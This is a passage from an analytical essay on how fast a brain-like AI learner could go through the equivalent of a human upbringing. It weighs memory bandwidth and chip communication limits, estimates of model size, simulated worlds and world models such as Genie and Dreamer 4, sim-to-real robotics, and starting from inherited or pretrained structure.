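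Current hardware is faster than the hardware in this example. NVIDIA says its Rubin GPU (a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI) holds 288 gigabytes and reads 19.2 terabytes per second. Four of them could hold the one-terabyte model and make 77 passes a second. A rack of 72 reads 1,400 terabytes per second, so it could run the model at 14 times human speed, or 1,400 passes a second. This assumes that the chips lose no time communicating. It also ignores the time that learning adds, since a model that changes its weights has to write them back to memory as well as read them.

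Chips read memory much more slowly than they do arithmetic, so running extra copies of a model adds little time. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* considers a 1.6-terabyte model on 20 H100s. The arithmetic for one pass takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes about 27 milliseconds. A chip can use each weight it fetches in hundreds of copies' calculations before the next weight arrives. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that an older chip running a small LLM can produce at most about 145 tokens a second for one user, but around 10,000 for many users together.

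Copies can share this work only if they have the same weights, but copies of a brain-like learner would begin to differ as soon as each learned something of its own. To keep sharing the work, they would have to pool what they learned at every update or keep their differences in a small separate store.

### When more chips stop helping

A model spread over more chips runs faster because each chip reads a smaller share of it. But the chips then have to exchange partial results, and this delay doesn't shrink as their number grows. If the learner needs *k* passes per subjective second, its contents take up *M* terabytes, the chips together read *R* terabytes per second, and each pass loses *d* seconds to communication, then

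$$f \le \frac{1}{k\,(M/R + d)}$$

More chips raise *R*, so *M*/*R* shrinks towards zero and *d* sets the limit.

In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) used a similar formula to calculate how fast LLMs could run for a single user. They work at NVIDIA and did the calculation for an imaginary chip based on one of its GPUs. The table gives their results, in tokens per second, for three models reading a short text.

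| Number of chips | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Llama 3, 405 billion | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 486 | 86 | 52 |
| 32 | 1,200 | 290 | 196 |
| 128 | 2,100 | 776 | 661 |

Using 16 times as many chips makes the largest model almost 13 times faster, but the smallest only about four times faster. The smallest model's weights take so little time to read that communication between chips soon takes up most of the time.

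Davies and colleagues assumed that the chips exchange results three times in each of a model's layers, and that each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips take part. The 405-billion-parameter model has 126 layers, so the exchanges add 0.57 milliseconds to every token. Even with infinitely fast memory, the model couldn't produce more than about 1,800 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues conclude that hardware can reach 2,000 tokens a second for one user, but that 10,000 would require smaller models or better algorithms.

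A brain-like learner might need far fewer exchanges than the large Llama model, which makes 378 per pass. Signals between distant parts of the brain take milliseconds to arrive, so the brain's algorithm must already work with long delays. If the learner exchanged results just once per pass, a delay of 1.5 microseconds would still allow it to run up to 6,700 times faster than a brain. With 378 exchanges, the limit would be about 18 times faster.

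The largest brain simulation so far takes advantage of the delays in the brain's signals. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe running a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. Signals in a brain take time to travel along nerve fibres, so a simulated signal sent to another part of the machine isn't due until 76 simulation steps later, on average. The computer can therefore send it in the background while it calculates the next steps.

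When Feng and colleagues used four times as many processors to simulate the whole brain, the simulation ran about 3.8 times faster. A simulation of half a brain ran 3.7 times faster with four times as many processors, but doubling the number again made it only 1.5 times faster, because the processors no longer had enough calculation to do while data passed between them. So extra hardware can speed up a single network wired like a brain, but the benefit eventually runs out.

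### A hundred gigabytes or a hundred terabytes?

Cannell thinks that GPUs could run a thousand copies of a brain-sized model at once, but could not run one copy a thousand times faster. He counts about 200 trillion synapses in a brain, at about five bits each, which comes to 125 terabytes. A GPU from 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run such a model at roughly the speed of a brain, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Developers would therefore need about 1,000 GPUs to store one model, and those GPUs could do the arithmetic for 1,000 copies. Each copy would run at about human speed, because the speed of reading from their shared memory would limit them all.

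He nevertheless expects training to be quick, and thinks about a thousand copies could finish it in a month or less once people understood the brain's algorithm. In a month, the copies would gather about 80 years of experience between them, but each would have only a month's worth. His estimate therefore depends on the copies being able to pool nearly everything they learn.

Byrnes thinks the model could be much smaller, because its size should depend on how much a person has learned rather than how many synapses hold it. He guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge an LLM has, and that this knowledge would compress to about ten billion bits. On that basis, the whole cortex would store at most about ten gigabytes. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a savant who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books.

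125 terabytes is 1,250 times as much as 100 gigabytes, and this accounts for most of their disagreement about speed. The table uses the Rubin GPU's figures and counts only the time to read memory.

| Contents read on each pass | GPUs for human speed | GPUs for 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes (Byrnes) | 1 | 53 |
| 1 terabyte | 6 | 521 |
| 125 terabytes (Cannell) | 652 | 65,000 |

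Less than one rack could run a learner at 100 times human speed if Byrnes's figure is right, but by Cannell's figure, running a single copy that fast would take more than the 40,000 GPUs that NVIDIA fits into a 100-megawatt data centre. The GPUs would also have to exchange results within a tenth of a millisecond on every pass. Davies and colleagues never spread one layer over more than 128 chips, because they thought communication among more would be too slow. Cannell's conclusion is therefore about right for a model of the size he assumes, though a rich developer could probably get somewhat above human speed.

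Cannell's main objection to the smaller figure is that a compressed memory takes more computation to use. Byrnes replies that GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, stores its knowledge compactly. Yet by his rough count, it uses about a tenth of the computation that the brain's language areas need for a comparable thought. He also doubts that a mind has to read its entire memory at every step. People often need a hint before they recall something, which suggests that most memories stay inactive until a related thought triggers them.

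Byrnes made his estimate for an AI that has already learned, and one that is still learning may need more capacity. In a later correction, he accepts that a learning system needs far more capacity than it takes to store the useful information it ends up with. He suggests that this is because the brain keeps track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence builds up for one of them. If so, developers could compress the AI after training but might have to train it at closer to full size. A small learner might also need more experience, since large networks learn more from each example. Halving the size of the model would double its speed at best, and would save no time if the smaller model then needed twice as much serial experience.

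In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes gives other reasons to expect a fast learner. Brains must run highly parallel algorithms because their parts are so slow. If a chip's parts switch ten million times faster, engineers could be 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work and still run the algorithm at 100 times human speed. This argument is weak by itself because it compares only switching speeds, while Cannell's limit comes from moving the contents of memory.

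He also estimates the speed from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, whose training took about 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations over 14 days. Thirty years of brain activity might take ten times as many. At AlphaStar's rate, that would take 140 days, a speed of about 80 subjective seconds per wall-clock second. But AlphaStar learned from many games at once, so its rate includes the work of many copies. Byrnes acknowledges that the comparison holds only if a brain-like algorithm can be split up as easily.

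Byrnes's most detailed argument concerns traffic between chips. The research group AI Impacts had compared brains and supercomputers by how many connections they could send signals across per second. In 2015, the best supercomputers couldn't quite match a brain in real time, which seemed to rule out anything much faster. Byrnes points out that in this test most signals travel from one chip to another, whereas most connections in the brain are short. He imagines 400 chips, each responsible for a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres across. Only the long fibres and those that happen to cross a boundary would then carry signals between chips, which would cut the traffic by a factor of a thousand or more.

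Byrnes warns readers to treat these numbers with great caution, because a second method gave 17 times as many fibres crossing each boundary. Even with that many fibres, most of the saving would remain. Feng and colleagues' model, based on brain scans, also has far denser connections within small blocks of tissue than between them. But Cannell's objection still applies even if connections are short, because each chip has to read its own share of the model from memory.

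### Simulating the calculator

Detailed brain simulations run much more slowly than brains. In November 2025, researchers announced a simulation of a mouse's entire cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to UEC (2025), a Japanese university whose researchers helped lead the project. GeekWire reported that each simulated second took up to 32 seconds to compute, a speed-up factor of about 0.03. At that rate, simulating twenty years would take 640 years.

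The human-sized simulation in *CerebroSim* took about 2,900 seconds of computing per run, but Feng and colleagues don't give its speed relative to a living brain. It also couldn't learn, because they left out changes in the synapses, which neuroscientists understand too little to model across a whole brain. Fixed synapses also save memory, because the program can recreate each one from a random seed when needed instead of storing it. A learner couldn't do this, because its synapses would hold what it had learned.

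We can learn little about a brain-like AI from these results, because it wouldn't have to imitate neurons. The mouse simulation divides each neuron into hundreds of interacting compartments because its makers want to study things like how disease spreads through the brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that even neuroscientists often need simpler models, since calculating every spike takes so much computation. An engineer who only wants the brain's abilities can leave out much more.

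Byrnes points out that a laptop can multiply numbers directly in a few clock cycles, or take vastly longer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. He also imagines thirty neurons wired in a loop so that a wave of activity goes round forever. A programmer who understood the circuit's purpose could replace all thirty with one line of code, $y = \sin(\omega t + \varphi)$.

Old video games are a real example. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. PCs at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play the games, but one programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to get it running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz machine. One program imitates even older games transistor by transistor. In 2011, it couldn't run *Pong*, from 1972, at its original speed on the fastest PC available.

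Byrnes guesses that direct implementation would cut the brain's computation by a factor of about 100, but he doesn't justify the number. The savings could be larger, because some of the brain's machinery may only make up for its slow parts. He thinks this is the main job of the cerebellum, which contains at least half of the brain's neurons. But engineers can only replace a circuit with one line of code if they know what the circuit does, so an early brain-like AI might run more slowly because it copies a lot of machinery that later versions could drop.

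### Small networks at a thousand times the speed of life

Some experimental chips, called neuromorphic, avoid the memory problem by storing and computing in the same place, as synapses do. BrainScaleS-2, developed in Europe, has a separate electronic circuit for each neuron and synapse. The voltages in these circuits behave like those in living cells, but the chip runs 1,000 times faster than biology, according to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022). In *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019), Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues describe small processors on the chip that can change its synapses according to a learning rule, so it can learn at high speed too.

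But one chip has only 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses, so it would take more than 760 million chips to match the number of synapses in a human brain. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) describes an earlier version that fits 40 million synapses on a silicon wafer and runs 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than biology. Matching the brain's synapse count would still take two and a half million wafers, and engineers would have to connect them all without losing the speed.

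Physics doesn't seem to rule out a large machine that runs 1,000 times faster than a brain. A signal that takes ten milliseconds to cross a brain would have ten microseconds to cross the machine, and at half the speed of light it could travel 1.5 kilometres in that time. Cannell estimates that neuromorphic hardware as efficient as the brain would use about 10 kilowatts at this speed. That would produce far too much heat for a skull, but a data centre uses about as much power for four NVIDIA GPUs. He accepts that such hardware could eventually run a brain-sized model much faster than a brain, although he expects human-level AI to arrive on GPUs first.

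The earlier BrainScaleS system is already too fast for most interaction with the outside world. *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020) explains that the system was not designed mainly for real-time work with sensors and robots. The network goes through an hour of experience in 3.6 seconds or less, and a robot arm can make only a few movements in that time.

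## Can simulated worlds supply the experience faster than real life?

Fast hardware shortens a brain-like learner's upbringing only if experience arrives as fast as the learner can think, and sources of experience differ enormously in speed. Suppose the learner runs at 100 times human speed. If it asks someone a question and the person replies in five seconds, it has waited more than eight subjective minutes. If it knocks a cup off a real table, the cup takes nearly 40 subjective seconds to reach the floor.

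| Source of experience | Speed of one stream, compared with real life | Reacts to the learner? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text and video | As fast as the learner can take it in | No |
| Old video games | Up to 100 | Yes |
| Physics simulator with one simple body | Tens | Yes |
| Worlds generated by a learned model | About 1 | Yes, for a minute or two |
| Physical robot | 1 | Yes |
| Conversation with a person | 1 | Yes |

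A computer can play an hour of film in 36 seconds, but film doesn't respond to what the learner does, as games do. The standard software for running Atari games, the Arcade Learning Environment of 2013, produces up to 6,000 frames a second, whereas the original console produced 60. AI companies also train LLMs on tasks such as programming, where a computer can run the task and check the result easily. But ordinary software isn't always quick enough for a fast learner. If a program takes a minute to run its tests, the wait would feel like an hour and forty minutes to a learner running at 100 times human speed.

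### Thirteen thousand years of *StarCraft*

The largest amounts of simulated experience come from games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft II* program, began by imitating 971,000 games between people, or about 18.5 years of play. Twelve agents then trained for 44 days, mostly against one another and earlier versions of themselves. Knoche estimates that the agents played for about 13,300 years, based on the rate at which they processed decisions. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's *Dota 2* system, played for even longer.

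Both systems accumulated their thousands of years of experience by playing many games in parallel. DeepMind ran 16,000 matches at once for each agent, which by Knoche's estimate means each match ran at a little over half its normal speed. OpenAI deliberately ran its games at about half speed because the same machines could then run slightly more than twice as many.

Robots learn to walk in much the same way. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot called ANYmal on a single GPU. They trained it to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and on slopes, stairs and obstacles in twenty. Robots that crossed their patch of ground moved on to a harder one, and those that didn't get far enough moved back to an easier one. Training updated the network 1,500 times,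 each time using about half a second of every robot's experience. Each robot therefore walked for about twelve and a half minutes, and the 4,000 robots together walked for 35 days.

| System | Total experience | Wall-clock time | Total speed, compared with real time | Speed of each scene | Longest experience in one scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 13,300 years | 44 days | 110,000 | 0.6 | 25 days |
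| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years | 10 months | 54,000 | 0.5 | 5 months |
| ANYmal on rough ground | 35 days | 20 minutes | 2,500 | 0.6 | 12.5 minutes |

The last two columns matter for serial experience, and in all three cases real life would have been faster. These systems are good evidence that many copies can learn at once, but not that one copy can go through a long upbringing quickly.

A simulator advances in small steps. If each step covers *h* seconds of simulated time and takes *τ* seconds to compute, one scene runs at *h*/*τ* times real speed, and *N* scenes running in parallel produce *Nh*/*τ* seconds of experience per real second. A GPU can run thousands of scenes at once, but it reduces *τ* much less, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

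A single simple scene can still run much faster than real life. In *MuJoCo* (2012), Todorov, Erez and Tassa reported about 400,000 calculations a second for a simulated humanoid on a machine with twelve processor cores, or about 30 microseconds per calculation on one core. If each calculation advances the simulation by two milliseconds, a single humanoid would run at about 67 times real speed, not counting the time its controller takes to choose a movement. A drawer full of cutlery would run much more slowly, because the simulator has to calculate every contact between the pieces.

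Speed claims for newer simulators usually add together the speeds of many simulations running in parallel. The makers of Genesis, released in 2024, advertised 430,000 times real time for a robot arm on one GPU, but their demonstration ran 30,000 arms at once. Each arm ran at about 14 times real speed and stood still for most of the test. Parallel simulation is still a standard tool in robotics. For example, *SOMA* (2026), about a four-legged robot that handles stacks of objects, cites both Rudin and colleagues' work and mjlab, a GPU framework from January 2026.

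Rudin and colleagues also found a limit to dividing experience among more robots. If they added robots without collecting more data per update, each robot contributed a shorter stretch of walking. When the stretches fell below about half a second, the algorithm learned poorly because it could no longer connect a movement with its effects. Half a second is long enough to reveal a bad step, but a child who breaks a promise may not learn the consequences until the following week.

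### Worlds that last a minute

Programmers have to build every object in an ordinary simulator, so most simulated worlds contain little of what a child encounters. A world model trained on video can produce much richer scenes. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a DeepMind model that turns a written description into a world a user can explore. The model produces 24 frames a second and keeps the world largely consistent for several minutes. If a user looks away from a tree and turns back within a minute, the tree should still be there. DeepMind also tested the model with SIMA, an AI agent that pursued goals in these worlds, although it could do little except move around.

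Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes the successor, which appeared in October 2026. It generates sound as well as pictures, and its characters can talk to the user. A separate Gemini model plans complicated events and adjusts the plan if the user interferes. But objects can still change or drift, and interactions among several independent characters remain hard to simulate. Google DeepMind says the model supports around a minute of continuous interaction. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes.

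Both Genie models run in real time, which suits a human visitor but is 100 times too slow for the learner in the example. They could in principle run faster, since a model can predict a cup's fall in less time than the cup would take to land. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a series of design changes that took a model of the game *Minecraft* from 0.8 frames a second to 21 on one H100 chip, compared with 20 for the game itself, and also improved the pictures.

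More hardware could probably raise the speed further. The part of this model that predicts the next frame has 1.6 billion parameters and runs four times per frame. At two bytes per parameter, reading the weights four times takes about four milliseconds, but each frame takes 48 milliseconds. Most of the time must therefore go to arithmetic and looking back at earlier frames, and several chips could share that work.

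A learner may not need every frame of a simulation. Someone planning a train journey thinks about boarding and arriving, and skips the hours between. A commenter on Knoche's essay calls this temporal abstraction and considers it crucial to how people learn from little data, though few existing world models can do it. A model that could skip uneventful stretches would save a learner much more time than one that generated them faster.

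The short duration of these worlds is a bigger obstacle than their speed. A minute is enough to learn how water pours, but a child also has to learn that a friend remembers yesterday's quarrel. Hand-built games can keep track of a world for years, but they track only what their programmers put in it. heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* reports that the Genie team is thinking mainly of robotics and disaster simulation, where a minute is often long enough. According to Knoche, Waymo already trains its driving software in a world model derived from Genie 3, which generates the car's camera and laser scanner readings.

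### Learning *Minecraft* without playing it

Hafner and colleagues used their *Minecraft* model to train an agent, Dreamer 4, that never played the real game during training. Its task was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player has to gather wood, make increasingly better tools, and dig.

The training had three stages. It began with 2,541 hours of video of people playing and a record of their actions. One network learned to compress each frame into a short code. A second network learned to predict the next code from earlier frames and the player's action. It learned this by recovering the correct code from versions mixed with random noise. Models of this kind often need 64 passes or more to turn noise into a clear picture, but Hafner and colleagues trained theirs to take larger steps and finish in four.

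They then extended the world model so that, given a task, it learned to choose the actions that human players had chosen and to recognise when the task had succeeded. At this point, the agent could imitate people but had no way to improve on them.

In the last stage, the agent practised inside the world model. Each session started from a moment in the recorded videos. The agent chose an action, the world model predicted the result, and the agent chose again. The part that recognised success supplied the rewards, while another part learned to estimate how much reward was still to come. Training made actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely, and it penalised the agent for straying too far from how the human players behaved.

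The agent then played 1,000 real games of an hour each, all in new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It found a diamond in 0.7%, which is poor by human standards, but imitation alone did worse. An earlier agent from OpenAI, which had imitated 270,000 hours of YouTube video, made sticks only 53% of the time. Imagined practice helped most with the hardest steps.

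Dreamer 4 could learn only things that its videos contained some evidence of. If no player had ever tried a certain recipe, the world model's prediction of the result would be a guess, and practising on a wrong guess would make the agent worse. When Hafner and colleagues left out all video of the Nether, an underworld of lava and red rock, the model predicted scenes there poorly. Players had also demonstrated the route to a diamond, and the researchers supplied the order of the steps as a series of prompts, so the agent didn't discover the route for itself.

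Its world model also retains only the last 9.6 seconds, so the agent couldn't practise going back to a chest it had left ten minutes before. Items in the player's inventory sometimes turned into other items. Even so, the model is much more accurate than earlier ones. People who tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. After a player had placed a few blocks, that earlier model tended to add large structures by itself, so an agent that practised there might wrongly learn that it only needed to start a wall.

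An earlier version of Dreamer learned to find diamonds without any human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy trained on *Minecraft* found one within 100 million steps of the real game, or about 1,400 hours at normal speed. That version had simpler controls for making tools than Dreamer 4, so their results aren't directly comparable. But unlike Dreamer 4, it could try something new in the game and see what happened. Imagined practice can turn existing knowledge into skill, but new facts have to come from the world or a record of it.

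### From the simulator to the stairs

Skills learned in simulation often get worse when a real robot uses them, a loss called the sim-to-real gap. Real floors are more slippery than expected, sensors are noisy and motors respond late. A learner may also depend on a mistake in the simulator, such as a foot that grips a little too well.

Engineers narrow the gap between simulation and reality by making the simulation less predictable. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a different amount of friction, added noise to its sensors and pushed it every ten seconds. A way of walking that works under all these conditions will probably work on a real floor too, even though nobody has measured that floor exactly. ANYmal's springy joints were hard to describe with equations, so the researchers used a neural network to predict how the joints would respond. They then ran the trained controller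 on the real robot.

Several kinds of movement learned in simulation now transfer well to real machines. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo and colleagues trained controllers for two-legged robots on a single GPU and used them on real robots. Swift, a racing drone, trained in a simulator corrected with data from real flights. In 2022 it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

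Hands are harder to simulate because small errors in modelling how fingers touch an object quickly add up. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube using about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The real hand solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. A brain-like learner might need far less simulated practice than that, but it would still practise with whatever errors the simulator contained.

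The alternative is to learn on a physical robot, which has no sim-to-real gap but can only gather experience in real time. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) write in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually avoid this because trial and error can damage a legged robot, and because finding good settings for the algorithm means repeating the whole learning process. Their method needed fewer trials and less adjustment, and a small four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to walk with it.

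Better algorithms have since made this much quicker. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) describes a real four-legged robot that learned to walk in 20 minutes. Rudin and colleagues' robots also took 20 minutes of wall-clock time but needed 2,500 times as much experience, though their task was harder because it included stairs. Still, a sufficiently efficient learner can pick up some physical skills so quickly in the real world that a simulator would save little time.

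### Two weeks contain 336 hours

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes considers the possibility that a learner would have to spend tens of thousands of hours, in order, handling real objects with a robot and chatting with people. Even infinitely fast computers wouldn't shorten that training. He thinks such training is highly unlikely to be necessary. He expects developers to use videos, books and virtual reality, with "comparatively little" practice on real objects "thrown in at the very end". He argues that people who have lived in the real world all their lives quickly learn to get around in virtual reality, so a learner trained in virtual reality should quickly learn to get around in the real world.

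The amount of real-time experience matters a great deal. If a fraction *r* of the serial experience *S* has to happen at ordinary speed, and the rest runs at a speed-up factor *f*, the whole upbringing takes

$$T = S\left(\frac{1-r}{f}+r\right)$$

Twenty years of serial experience, sped up 100 times, would take 73 days if none of it had to happen in real time, 145 days if 1% did, and about 2.2 years if 10% did. Byrnes's forecast of "a couple weeks" allows even less real-time experience. Two weeks is 336 hours, so a single copy could spend at most about 0.33% of a human's 102,000 waking hours in the real world, even if the rest of its training took no time.

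For physical skills, 336 hours might be plenty. A teenager needs about thirty hours of driving lessons, and Dreamer 4 offers some direct support for watching first and acting later. Hafner and colleagues trained one version of its world model on all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' actions for only 100 of them. By one measure, it predicted the effects of actions 85% as well as a model trained on every action, and by another it did equally well. It could also predict the effects of actions in the Nether when trained only on actions from the ordinary *Minecraft* world, as long as its training included some video of the Nether.

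An experiment with kittens points the same way. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten in each pair walked around and pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same thing. The kittens that had only ridden in the basket didn't put out their paws when approaching a surface, or avoid what looked like a steep drop. Watching alone had left them unable to use what they saw, but two days of moving freely in a lighted room were enough for them to behave normally.

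Babies seem to learn much less from recorded speech than from live speech. In a 2003 study by Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu, nine-month-old American babies spent twelve sessions with Mandarin speakers who read and played with them. The babies learned to tell apart two Mandarin sounds that English doesn't distinguish. Other babies watched or heard recordings of the same speakers and learned nothing measurable. A machine might not have this weakness, and LLMs learn a great deal from recorded language. But a machine with the brain's algorithm and drives could also ignore speech that isn't addressed to it.

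Byrnes's comparison with virtual reality is weaker support than it looks. People who put on a headset already understand solid objects, and a virtual world imitates the real one closely enough for that knowledge to apply. A learner raised in simple virtual worlds would instead be moving to a world with more in it. It might adapt quickly to the weight of a real cup but take much longer to learn everything its virtual worlds had left out.

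### What no simulator knows

A simulator can only return results that somebody programmed into it or that a model learned from data. It can't show whether an untested drug works, because nobody knows yet. A simulated chef could adjust a soufflé a thousand times in a morning, but no existing simulator could predict how each version would taste. Some experience therefore has to come from real events, such as a chemical reaction, a wheat harvest or an election, and these take the same time however fast the learner thinks.

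Most of what people learn on the way to adulthood doesn't require new results, because others have already run the experiments and written down what they found. A schoolgirl can look up the boiling point of water if her thermometer breaks. The need for new results therefore delays a learner much more when it tries to go beyond what people know than when it is catching up with them. But some working knowledge never gets written down, such as how a particular machine sounds just before it fails, and a learner would have to get that from real workplaces or recordings of them.

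The company of other people is harder to replace than experiments, because almost every human upbringing depends on it from the start. The creatures in Chiang's novella had to slow down because people couldn't talk fast enough.

LLMs can supply conversation faster than real life. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces roughly three and a half tokens a second, so a partner for a learner running at 100 times human speed would need to produce about 350. Davies and colleagues calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model spread over 32 chips could produce several times that. A brain-like learner could therefore have a conversational partner that kept up with it, at least in text. A partner with a face and a body would require learned worlds that run faster than Genie 4.

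Whether the learner would benefit depends partly on why the babies ignored the recordings. In *Skype Me!* (2014), Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff taught new verbs to toddlers aged two to two and a half. The children learned the verbs as well over a live video call as in person, but did not learn them from a recording of a call with another child. Apparently they needed someone who responded to them, even if that person wasn't in the room. An LLM can respond too, although nobody has tried raising a child-like learner with one.

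Developers already use simulated people to train LLMs. Knoche's examples are Moonshot's Kimi K2, a system from Salesforce, and Google's medical system AMIE, which practised on simulated patients. When AMIE later held text consultations with human actors playing patients, specialist doctors rated it above primary care physicians on 30 of 32 measures. This is good evidence that practice with simulated people can carry over to real ones. But AMIE started as an LLM and had also trained on real medical conversations, and the physicians weren't used to treating patients by typing.

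AMIE's conversations were also short. A parent might notice over several years that his child lies when she is frightened, and change how he asks her questions. An LLM playing the parent would have to remember years of interaction and keep a consistent character throughout, which existing models do badly. It would also get some things about people wrong, and a learner with no other company would have no way to notice, just as an agent trained in a faulty simulation of *Minecraft* might believe that walls finish building themselves.

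Brain-like learners could also interact with one another at full speed. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammar by interacting with one another, but they didn't create arithmetic and law, so the learners would still need books or teachers for most of what adults know. Developers could then use the scarce real-time hours for contact with people. If people talked in shifts to one copy that didn't sleep, it could hear about three million words in two weeks, roughly what a small child hears from adults in a year.

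## Can pretrained components replace the early years?

A fast learner in a good simulator still has to go through infancy, unless engineers can give it some of what infants learn. Engineers might do this in four ways, each of which requires something else to have the experience first.

| Method | What the new learner starts with | Where that comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Build in structure | Useful wiring and learning rules | Evolution, or researchers who imitate it |
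| Install a pretrained component | A finished part, such as a vision network, language model or world model | Another system, perhaps of a different design |
| Copy a teacher, then learn alone | Behaviour like the teacher's | An existing AI |
| Duplicate a grown learner | Everything the original knows | A brain-like learner that has already grown up |

Evidence on the first three comes from animals and ordinary neural networks. The fourth is trivial for existing software, but nobody has a mature brain-like learner to copy.

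### What fits in a genome

Spiders can hunt from birth, and a colt can walk within hours. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that such abilities come from the genome rather than from a very clever learning algorithm. He points out that closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and that a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

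By Zador's figures, though, the genome is far too small to list the brain's wiring. It holds at most six billion bits. A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, so identifying the neuron at the far end of one connection takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37 bits. Listing 10<sup>14</sup> connections would take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes must therefore supply rules for growing the wiring. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size.

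Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ability such rules can pass on. They briefly trained a network of about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a much smaller network, the "genome", to predict the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. They replaced the large network's weights with the small network's output, trained the large network a little more, and repeated the cycle many times.

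The final genome was 322 times smaller than the network it described. A network built from it recognised 94% of digits with no further training, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% for a fully trained network. With a genome 1,038 times smaller, the score fell to 79%. The brain's wiring would have to be compressed several hundred times more than that, so the experiment doesn't show that a real genome could pass on this much ability.

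The inherited wiring gave the network a head start but didn't make it learn faster. On a harder task with colour photographs, a rebuilt network started at 76% accuracy, then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had already reached that level. Wiring inherited from a different task could even slow learning. A network built to read digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one with random weights. When Shuvaev and colleagues used wiring from a photograph network to help another learn house numbers, passing on the first two layers helped, but passing on the last two slowed learning. The first layers of a vision network usually detect simple features such as edges, which are useful for almost any picture.

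Engineers could give a brain-like AI more starting information than the roughly one gigabyte that a genome holds. They could install a complete set of weights, as they already do in transfer learning, where a network trained on one task becomes the starting point for another. Zador suspects that the genome's small capacity is partly an advantage, because it only has room for fairly general rules. If Byrnes is right that the cortex starts without useful content, installing knowledge there would have no precedent in nature, and engineers would have to test whether it worked.

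### Practice on meaningless patterns

A learner might also benefit from practising on artificial data before it meets the real world. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests this with language models. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its neighbours. The researchers used a 12 by 12 grid with ten possible values per cell, and each sequence had a new rule, given by a small random neural network. They discarded sequences that a standard file-compression program could shrink by half or more, because those were too predictable.

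They then trained language models to predict how the grids would change, which requires working out each hidden rule from the earlier grids. After 164 million tokens, they switched the models to ordinary text, keeping all the weights except those that handle particular tokens. These models reached a given quality of prediction 1.3 to 1.6 times faster than models that began with text, even counting the time spent on grids. The benefit came mostly from the attention layers, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on at each step. Scores on reasoning tests rose too, but some gains were small. For example, with 32 tries per problem, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

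*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* casts doubt on the explanation. It reproduces a 5.4% improvement in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. But when the researchers gave the token weights much smaller random starting values, both kinds of model improved, and the ones without grid practice caught up. Similarly, when Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled their digit network's inherited weights, which destroyed the wiring, the network began at chance but still learned markedly faster than usual. Some of the benefit that looks like inherited knowledge may just come from starting weights of a convenient size.

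The grids did help models that later trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even with better starting weights. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. A child hears tens of millions of words, so a brain-like learner given that much language might benefit from such practice. But when the researchers held total computation fixed, models that repeated the same 100 million tokens of text predicted new text better than models given any of the artificial exercises.

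### Robots that have seen the internet

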